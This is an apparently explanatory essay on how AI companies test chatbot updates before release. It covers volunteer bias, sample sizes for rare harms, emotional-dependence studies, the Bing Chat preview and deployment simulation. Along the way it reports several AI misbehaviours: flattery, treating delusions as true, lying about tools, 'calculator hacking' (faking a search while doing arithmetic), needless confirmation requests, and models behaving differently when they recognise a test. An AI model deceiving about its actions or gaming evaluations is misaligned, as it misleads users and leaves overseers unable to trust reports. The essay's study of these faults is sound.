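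Lonely users could also be more likely to volunteer, perhaps because the chatbot matters more to them. The test would then exaggerate the problem. Unless the company measures loneliness, it can't tell whether the test has exaggerated the problem or understated it.

A company could try to measure loneliness with a short questionnaire, but it would need answers from a representative group of users as well as from testers, and people who refused the test might also refuse the questionnaire. Proneness to delusion is even harder to measure, because a man who thinks he has discovered a new law of physics would not describe this as a delusion on a form. A responsible company will also have tried to exclude people who are clearly in crisis, and better statistics cannot show what would have happened to them in the test.

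### Finding a fault without counting it

Many of these problems disappear if the company only wants to know whether a fault exists. Engineers can confirm a dangerous reply by trying the same prompt, whether or not the tester who reported it is typical.

Microsoft's *A Tale of Two Kernels* (2017) claims that one or two Windows Insiders can sometimes represent hundreds, thousands, or even hundreds of thousands of users. This is plausible, but the same two reports can come from a fault that affects hundreds of people or one that affects hundreds of thousands. An AI company may be able to fix a fault without knowing how many people it affects. It needs that number if the fix would make the model worse in some other way, or if it has to choose between two imperfect versions.

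Even finding a fault requires testers who can encounter it. Mozilla released Firefox 23 without detecting a crash associated with Radeon graphics hardware, and its staff blamed the small test audience. They proposed giving later versions to all beta users a few days before release. A chatbot's fault might similarly appear only for users with a particular language, belief or family problem. Variety among testers is therefore more useful for finding faults than an exact match with the user population. A company might recruit a larger share of people with health anxiety than it has among its users, if it could protect them properly.

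Heavy users can also reveal some faults sooner. If a fault appears in one conversation in 500, someone who has 20 conversations a week has about an 11% chance of seeing it within three weeks, while someone who has two a week has about a 1% chance. But heavy users may never make a beginner's mistakes. Someone who knows that chatbots invent legal cases will check a citation, and so may not discover how convincing the candidate model is to someone who doesn't know this.

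Randomised comparisons between versions are also more robust than simple averages, because volunteers' general enthusiasm cancels out. The remaining bias depends on the correlation between volunteering and how much the update would change a person's rating. That correlation could be close to zero, but people who already love the chatbot may enjoy a warmer version much more than others would. *Big data, big problems* makes the related point that the correlation in Meng's formula doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends.

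Volunteers are most likely to mislead developers on questions of taste. Microsoft changed which running programs appeared on the Windows 10 taskbar because Insiders marginally preferred the change. In an opinion column, The Register (2015) criticised this decision and argued that it could confuse hundreds of millions of ordinary users. One Insider's report can establish that a button is broken, but a slight preference among people who love Windows is poor evidence of what everyone else wants. Likewise, a slight preference for a warmer chatbot among its fans is poor evidence of what its other users want.

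### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Even when volunteers are representative of all users, their average response can hide a small group that reacts strongly. For example, after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested, and their protests brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Some of them had become attached to the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

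OpenAI (2026) later said that it had acted on feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who are paying customers. These users wanted more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI used this feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gave users more control over how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

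If 0.1% of a service's 800 million users are attached to GPT-4o, that is 800,000 people, but they barely affect average satisfaction. Suppose replacing the model lowers their satisfaction by 50 points and raises everyone else's by one. The average still rises by about 0.95 points. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about one person from this group, and the company would probably dismiss that person's answer as an outlier.

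Volunteers might do better here. If attached users were 50 times as likely as others to join, a test with 1,000 people would include about 48 of them. Their complaints would be hard to miss, although the company would be wrong to conclude that nearly 5% of all users felt the same way. Attached users could also be completely absent from a test with 800,000 volunteers, and the correlation between belonging to the group and taking part would still be only about −0.001.

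OpenAI's figure of 0.1% doesn't depend on volunteers, but it measures daily use rather than attachment. Free users could not choose GPT-4o after its return, even if they missed it, and some paying users who missed it had probably switched to GPT-5.2. The number of people attached to the model may therefore have been considerably larger than the number still using it.

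## Rare harms, slow harms and the size of the test

A random sample of 1,000 users would include, on average, one of the 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o each day, and more than a third of such samples would include none. A company planning an alpha phase therefore has to decide how rare a harm it wants to be able to find. It must also decide how long to wait, because some harms take weeks to develop, however many people take part.

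### The chance of including one case

Suppose that a share *p* of users have some condition and that the testers are a random sample. Each tester has a probability of 1 − *p* of not having the condition. If the testers are independent of one another, the chance that none of *n* testers has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of including at least one person who does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a condition affects one user in ten, a group of ten testers has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one person with it, so about a third of such groups would include nobody with the condition.

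The company can also work backwards from a test that found no cases. It finds the largest *p* that would still have had a 5% chance of producing that result by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 1,000 testers has the condition, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of users have it. For ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 according to Altman, 0.3% is 2.4 million people.

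Some of the most serious conditions are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Around 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and a partly overlapping 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

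| Condition | Share of weekly users | Chance that 1,000 testers include a case | Testers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 50% | About 4,280 |
| Potentially heightened attachment | 0.15% | 78% | About 2,000 |

These rates describe users and do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. Some people in any large population have psychosis or mania in a given week, and some of them will use a chatbot. OpenAI also called the figures initial estimates that could change materially as its methods improved.

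A real alpha phase would probably do worse than the table suggests. The company would have tried to exclude people in crisis, and volunteers differ from other users in other ways too. A test could also include a person with signs of mania and still miss a fault, because the candidate may respond well to that person. If it mishandles one in five such people, only 0.014% of users encounter the fault in a given week. The company would then need about 21,400 testers for a 95% chance of including one of them, and somebody would still have to notice the bad reply. However, a three-week test could include up to three times as many cases as a one-week test, if different people show signs each week.

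The calculation is more favourable for faults that depend on the prompt rather than the person. If 1,000 testers each have 60 conversations, the company can treat them as roughly 60,000 separate trials. If none of them shows the fault, that would suggest it occurs in fewer than one conversation in 20,000. But 60 conversations with a healthy tester provide no evidence about how the candidate responds to someone who is manic.

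For that purpose, the company can write or collect difficult conversations and test the candidate on them. OpenAI did this with more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health. An alpha test would need about 1.4 million randomly chosen testers to include 1,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania in a week. OpenAI's automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as desired in 92% of the conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. These percentages don't represent ordinary use, because the conversations were deliberately hard. Clinicians who rated model responses also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, a gap of 65 points is obvious in a set of this size, and an alpha phase would be a slow and unreliable way to find the same fault.

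### Detecting an increase

To learn whether an update makes a condition such as mania more common, the company again needs a randomised comparison with the old version. If the condition is rare, both groups of users have to be very large.

Their exact size depends on how many mistakes the company will accept. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size. The second figure is the test's power. If the rate is *p*₁ on the old version and *p*₂ on the new one, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

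*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms in either direction and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. For a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%, the calculation is

7.85 × 0.0020976 / 0.00000049 ≈ 33,600.

With 33,600 people on each version, the company would expect about 24 cases on the old version and 47 on the new one. Smaller increases require much larger groups, because the gap between the rates is squared:

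| Rate on the old version | Rate on the new version | People needed on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | About 280 |
| 0.15% | 0.30% | About 15,700 |
| 0.07% | 0.14% | About 33,600 |
| 0.07% | 0.105% | About 112,000 |

The first row uses the invented rates from an earlier example for how often uninformed testers reported flattery. A test with a few hundred volunteers on each version could detect that change, but would almost certainly miss a doubling in psychosis.

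These figures hold only if the company identifies every case correctly. In practice it would use an automated classifier, and when a condition is rare, many of the people that even a good classifier flags don't have it. Suppose the classifier finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 other users. Among 100,000 users of the old version, 70 would have signs of psychosis or mania. The classifier would flag 63 of them, along with about 100 people who had no such signs. Because these false alarms make the difference between the versions harder to detect, the company would need about 77,000 people in each group instead of 33,600. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease, in which an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

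A company as large as OpenAI could easily find two groups of 77,000 for a silent A/B test, since together they are about 0.02% of 800 million users. The objection to a silent test is ethical. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) argues that users should know about any experiment relating to emotional well-being and should opt in to it. Phang and several co-authors worked at OpenAI. If the company follows their principle, it has to recruit tens of thousands of informed volunteers or accept that it won't detect a doubling before launch.

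### Forecasting rare replies from a small sample

Engineers can learn more from a small test if they measure how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to do this for individual replies. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that got a safe answer once might get a dangerous one once in a thousand attempts. This rate is called the prompt's elicitation probability. A test that samples one answer per prompt will usually miss the dangerous answer.

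The method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, and estimate each one's elicitation probability. One way is to have the model answer each prompt many times and count the bad answers.
2. Keep the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, since most of the risk usually comes from prompts like these.
3. Convert each probability *P* into a score, −ln(−ln *P*), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line.
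4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the worst prompt in 100 produces a dangerous answer 0.034% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1.8% of the time. If *P* is the probability of a dangerous answer, −ln *P* is 8 for the first prompt and 4 for the second, so it halves when the number of prompts increases tenfold. If the pattern continues, −ln *P* will be 2 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000, which means those prompts will produce dangerous answers 14% and 37% of the time. The engineers would have good reason to fix the model, although no prompt in their test produced a dangerous answer as often as one time in 50.

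Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very wrong. Larger samples helped, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores.

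Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. Sampling so many answers takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's internal activity to concentrate on rare outputs, and suggests using its estimates in the forecasts.

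An alpha phase could supply the prompts. For example, the company could take 1,000 requests for medical advice from testers who agreed to this use, have the candidate answer each one 100 times, and look for answers that encourage people to stop taking their medication. It could then forecast the worst result for 100,000 requests without recruiting more testers.

The forecast depends on later prompts resembling the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues studied changes only in the number of prompts, not in the kind. If the company has excluded people in crisis from its alpha phase, the forecast will not cover the messages those people send after launch. The researchers also never tested a forecast across more than about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to billions spans at least six. Most importantly, the method forecasts replies, so it cannot predict whether someone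 will see less of her friends after two months of replies that were each harmless.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab investigated this kind of slow effect in two studies published in March 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which adults in the United States agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people enrolled, 981 completed the study and received $100 each.

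The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. Each day, participants discussed anything they liked, a set impersonal topic or a set personal one, such as what they were most grateful for. They filled in weekly questionnaires about their loneliness, how much they socialised, their emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes harm.

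| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | Problematic use (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

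All these differences were statistically significant but small. Participants who used ChatGPT more socialised less, by 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The warmer design was not the more harmful one, which is a reason not to assume that a friendly manner always creates dependence.

Only the first three rows can support causal claims, and even those need some care. The researchers adjusted the results for time spent with the chatbot, but the chatbot itself affected that time. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If people use a model more because it is more engaging, the extra use is part of the model's effect, and adjusting for it could hide some of the harm. More than 60% of those enrolled also failed to complete the study or meet its conditions. If people left the groups for different reasons, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

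On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks and socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT, the holidays or the season could have caused these changes.

The last row is a correlation. People who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent at the end, even after allowing for their starting scores. The chatbot may have made them lonelier, or something else, such as a break-up, may have made them lonelier and given them more time to chat. In their analysis of the same experiment, Phang and colleagues show how hard it is to tell which. Participants who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT more (a correlation of −0.09), and those who used it more tended to socialise less by the end (−0.22). But people who had socialised least at the start tended to improve slightly. This may have been regression to the mean, the tendency of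 unusually low scores to rise on a second measurement.

### The heaviest users

In the second study, Phang and colleagues examined ordinary use of ChatGPT, concentrating on Advanced Voice Mode. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as affection, loneliness and requests for emotional support. They also received 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from a random sample of voice users. Heavy users were those who had been among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day.

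The survey found only small differences between the groups. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and were slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, but most people in both groups did not see it as a friend. Answering was voluntary, so the results may not describe either group accurately.

The pattern in the conversations was much more uneven. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but some people in the top tenth triggered them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers followed heavy users for up to three months and found that most stayed the same or became less emotional with ChatGPT, while a small group became more so. They couldn't tell whether the model or events in people's lives had caused the increase.

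In the experiment, too, most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes a day, but one averaged nearly 28. Participants in the highest deciles of use had significant increases in emotional dependence and decreases in socialising. The most common condition in the top decile was the engaging voice with no set topic.

A company can miss harm concentrated among heavy users if it averages over everyone. Suppose a candidate raises emotional dependence by 0.3 points among the heaviest tenth of users and has no effect on the rest. The average rises by only 0.03 points. Scores in the experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.73 early on, so a company would need a random sample of about 9,300 people on each version to detect the change. If it recruited only from the heaviest tenth, about 93 on each version would be enough. It would have to choose them by their use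 of the old version, because choosing people who became heavy users of the candidate would undo the randomization.

Giving volunteers a questionnaire before the test also reduces the number of people needed. To detect an average rise of 0.1 points in dependence, the company would need about 840 people on each version if it measured them only at the end. If people's first and last scores had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first score would reduce this to about 300 on each version, or 600 in total. Because people drop out, the company would need to recruit about 1,550 volunteers to get 600 finishers at the experiment's completion rate.

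Four weeks may also be too short. Phang and colleagues list this among the experiment's limitations, along with its artificial tasks and reliance on self-reports. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint summary with MIT, adds that both studies excluded people who said they were under 18 and advises against generalising from the results. No comparable experiment has randomly assigned people to an old or a new version of the same chatbot for several months, so nobody knows how long an alpha phase would need to last to find a slow harm.

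### Long conversations

Some harms develop over many messages in one evening, so testers can look for them without waiting for weeks. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT handled conversations in which a user's delusional or conspiratorial ideas could build up. They used another language model, Kimi K2, to play the user, starting from 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and new scientific theories. Each conversation lasted 20 exchanges.

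The researchers ran every scenario with GPT-4o and GPT-5, on the ChatGPT website and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the messages into the website by hand. They graded each reply for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

On the website, GPT-4o produced about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, adjusted for severity. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth exchange and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent until near the end of the conversation. A tester who stopped after five messages could easily have concluded that GPT-4o was safer in this respect. GPT-5 still used flattery nearly once per reply.

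The results depended heavily on where and when the researchers ran the test. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, although OpenAI describes the API version as a way to evaluate the one in ChatGPT. This is a good reason to give alpha testers the candidate in the normal app. When GPT-5 was tested through the API in August 2025, bad behaviour was about ten times as common as good behaviour, but in October good behaviour was far more common. The results of an alpha phase would no longer apply after a change that large.

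This was a small study with no real users. Two human graders agreed only moderately on individual behaviours (a correlation of 0.41), and the researchers used temporary chats, which excluded any effect of memory. The conversations had 20 exchanges, which the researchers note is far fewer than many real users have in a sitting. The findings about timing and interfaces are therefore more useful as warnings about test design than as estimates of how ChatGPT behaves in general.

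Ordinary users may not notice when a company improves its handling of such conversations. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising risks that become clear only over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies with and without them. Volunteers who used the candidate for recipes and emails would probably have nothing to report, whether or not the feature worked.

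### The Bing Chat preview

Microsoft's preview of Bing Chat in February 2023 is the clearest case of a limited release that exposed a fault in a chatbot's behaviour. Microsoft had combined its search engine with a language model from OpenAI and given early access to people in more than 169 countries. Users could ask follow-up questions, and many began to talk to the chatbot about subjects other than their searches.

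Some of these conversations became hostile or disturbing. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* reported that Bing Chat called one user an "enemy" and asked the user to stop talking to it. Another user showed it claiming to be perfect and never wrong. GeekWire described New York Times columnist Kevin Roose's account of a conversation that unsettled him so much he couldn't sleep.

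In a review after the preview's first week, Microsoft found that Bing Chat could become repetitive, or respond in a tone the company did not intend, in sessions of 15 or more questions. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* reports the company's explanation that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft also admitted in the review (*The new Bing & Edge*) that it had not "fully envisioned" people using the chatbot for social entertainment.

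On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. *The new Bing & Edge*, its announcement to early users, said that most people found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft raised the session limit to six the following week (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*), and users reported a limit of 20 by the end of March (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*, 2023). The low limit quickly stopped the worst conversations, but it also prevented Microsoft from learning how the model behaved in long ones.

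The early users were valuable because they did things Microsoft had not planned for. OnMSFT reported that 71% of ratings in the first week were positive, so the average rating would not have revealed the problem. In May, Microsoft (2023) called real-world testing in the preview critical to its success and to its ability to admit more users.

But Microsoft probably didn't need so large a preview to find this fault. If 1,000 testers had each had ten conversations and 1% of those had reached 50 messages, the test would have produced about 100 very long conversations. A private test could have done this within days, provided that testers felt free to chat about anything. Instead, people discovered the fault in public, and their screenshots spread on Twitter. That publicity may have made Microsoft act faster than private reports would have. The fault was also easier to recognize than those in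 most updates, because nobody needs a comparison group or a month of questionnaires to see that a search engine shouldn't call its user an enemy.

### How many testers, and for how long

How long a test must run is less certain than how many testers it needs, especially for slow harms. In its first year, GPT-4o had a major update about every ten weeks. At that pace, a company that tested each update for three months would often have a newer version ready before the test ended. In practice, it would have to keep looking for slow harms after release, with some users staying on the old version for comparison.

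| Type of fault | Example | Number of testers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and immediate | Reports of excessive flattery rise from 4% to 10% | About 280 on each version | Several days |
| Common and slow | Average emotional dependence rises by 0.1 points out of 5 | About 840 finishers on each version, or 300 with a suitable questionnaire beforehand | At least four weeks |
| Rare and immediate | The candidate mishandles one in five users with signs of psychosis or mania | About 21,400 for a 95% chance of including one such case | About a week, though prepared conversations are faster and more reliable |
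| Rare and slow | The share of users with heightened attachment doubles from 0.15%, or the share with signs of psychosis or mania doubles from 0.07% | About 15,700 on each version for attachment, or 33,600 for psychosis or mania | Probably months |

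## Replaying past conversations instead of recruiting testers

An AI company already has millions of conversations between users and the old version of its chatbot. It can have the candidate model write the next reply in some of them and study the results without showing them to any user. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) studies this method, called deployment simulation, and reports that it had already informed some of the company's release decisions.

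### The five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. **Sample recent conversations.** Engineers pick users' messages at random from recent use of the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
2. **Write the next reply.** The candidate answers the message in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
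3. **Search for new faults.** An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. **Estimate rates.** For each fault, a language model with fixed instructions marks the replies that contain it. The share of marked replies is the forecast for after release.
5. **Check the estimates.** After release, the engineers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

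Suppose the woman with the bakery plan asked the old model whether to resign, and it advised her to wait. The engineers remove that advice and have the candidate model answer her question instead. If it tells her to resign, the engineers find out without her ever seeing the reply. If 100 of 200,000 replayed conversations end with advice like this, the engineers forecast 50 such replies per 100,000.

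The fifth step is the most unusual. A forecast of 50 per 100,000 can be proved wrong by what happens after release, unlike a score on difficult prompts, which doesn't predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. Some of OpenAI's forecasts turned out to be badly wrong.

### What the study found

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour, such as hateful content and false claims about using tools, and used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader.

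GPT-5.4 provided the strictest test. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The main results use the April forecasts, which the team registered before first looking at the real outcomes on 21 April.

Over three releases, replay was better at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common than OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which consists of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. In the nine categories of forbidden content that both methods covered, there were 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all the tracked categories, replay was right in 84% of such cases.

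The gap between 92% and 54% slightly overstates replay's advantage. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt. The test therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, replay predicted 9 out of 10 directions correctly and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Replay forecast extremism rates between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000, so it probably got those three directions right on the basis of a few replies.

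Replay also predicts how common a fault will be. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. This is accurate enough to distinguish a rare fault from a common one, although the 1.5 figure includes retrospective forecasts for the earlier models.

The audit for new faults had one success, which was also retrospective. Williams and colleagues found that it would have caught a GPT-5.1 behavior called calculator hacking before release. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something.

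### Where the forecasts failed

A company can forecast without running any tests by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replay did not beat this assumption overall for GPT-5.4. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and a test of its average advantage found no evidence of one (p = 0.66).

Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a prediction of no change was hard to improve on. Replay was closer than that prediction in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The company doesn't know before release which categories will change.

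The result also depends heavily on the common faults. The researchers scored each forecast as

−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the forecast rate and *q* is the real one. Lower scores are better, and being wrong by a factor of two costs more when a fault is common. Replay did so badly on one common fault, fabricated facts, that it would have come out ahead on average without it. The test therefore doesn't show that replay is useless, only that 20 categories from one release did not establish a general advantage.

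Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were excellent and others were very poor:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
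| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Calculator hacking tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast rate. A company that relied on the simulation would have thought it had nearly eliminated the problem.

Replay forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in eight of the 20 categories and got the direction right in five. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), it forecast that the behaviour would become less common, but it became more common. Eight forecasts are a small sample, but wrongly predicting an improvement is the most dangerous kind of error for a release decision.

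To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any difference had to come from the simulated conditions. Those conditions caused most of the largest errors. Had they been perfect, the worst error would still have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was generating replies through a different system from ChatGPT's. It has since addressed this, so later forecasts may be better.

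Replay also misses rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If users sent a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit could occur nearly 5,000 times a day. Replaying more conversations lowers the limit, but a run of one million still has only about a 10% chance of including a fault that occurs once in ten million.

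Unknown faults have to be more common still to be detected. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations and could rule out new kinds of misaligned behaviour only if they occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. Even for this, they had to assume that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times.

### Sycophancy was not on the list

The 20 categories in the paper's appendix cover forbidden content, deception about the model's work and a few other faults, but not sycophancy. Advice to resign and open a bakery would probably not fit any of them.

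The two closest categories are mental health, which covers replies that reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and emotional reliance, which covers encouragement of harmful dependency. Replay forecast a slight fall in both, but mental health faults became about 1.5 times as common and emotional reliance faults about 2.5 times as common. Among the categories with a large change, assuming no change was more accurate than replay only for these two and calculator hacking.

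The mental health error could be chance, because a forecast of 3.1 per 100,000 is about six replies in a run of 200,000. The emotional reliance error is too large for that. It may have come from the simulated conditions, which OpenAI can improve, or from people talking to GPT-5.4 differently, which is much harder to fix. This release is the study's most relevant evidence on behaviourally sensitive updates, and it is discouraging, though one release is not enough to conclude that replay is generally poor at predicting a change of manner. The study also left out the "Instant" models, which received most of the changes of tone that OpenAI announced in early 2026.

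OpenAI points out that the method could measure any property of a model's replies. Flattery should be easier to count than the faults in the study, because it is much more common. If OpenAI had replayed a few thousand conversations using HH in April 2025, a reasonable grader would very likely have found the excessive praise. But OpenAI's launch process had no measure of sycophancy then, and someone still has to decide what to measure even when the conversations are real. The audit for new faults might have detected the flattery without instructions to look for it, though nobody has tested this.

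### Whether the model can recognise a test

Test results are misleading if a model behaves better in tests than it does with users. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests.

Replayed conversations contain few clues, because a real person wrote the user's messages for a real purpose. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation:

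| Type of conversation | Labelled as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The model seemed to identify conventional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled largely involved homework or people trying out what the model could do.

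This is strong evidence that replay resembles ordinary chat, but the contrast with other tests is partly due to which ones were chosen. The other tests included mathematics competitions, programming tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. A carefully written conversation about a failing marriage might look much more natural. OpenAI also says that many of its conventional tests use real messages and so don't have this problem.

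The advantage may shrink with newer models and more complicated tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI's employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live computer systems would have been dangerous, so another language model imitated the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. A judge shown the original and Astra's replay side by side mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

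Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in this replay, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Some of that improvement might disappear in real use if Astra was better at detecting the test. OpenAI therefore looked separately at tasks where neither model had shown awareness of being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, though a model can detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

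An alpha phase has the advantage of real tools and real users, but it can also look like a test to the model. When volunteers propose absurd businesses to see whether the model will praise them, their messages closely resemble the kind that GPT-5.2 mistook for an evaluation. Their ordinary requests show more about how the model will behave after launch.

### Replay and volunteers compared

| | Replay | Opt-in alpha phase |
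|---|---|---|
| Who could be harmed by a bad reply | No user, since none sees the reply | Testers, and people affected by what they do |
| Whose conversations it covers | Users who permit the use of their data | Users who apply or accept an invitation |
| Scale | Hundreds of thousands of replies, at the cost of computing | As many people as the company can recruit and support |
| What the company learns | How often a reply contains a fault that a grader or audit can detect | What testers notice, and how they respond over time |
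| Length of contact with the candidate | One reply | Whole conversations, over days or weeks |
| Tools and files | Imitated or left out | Real |

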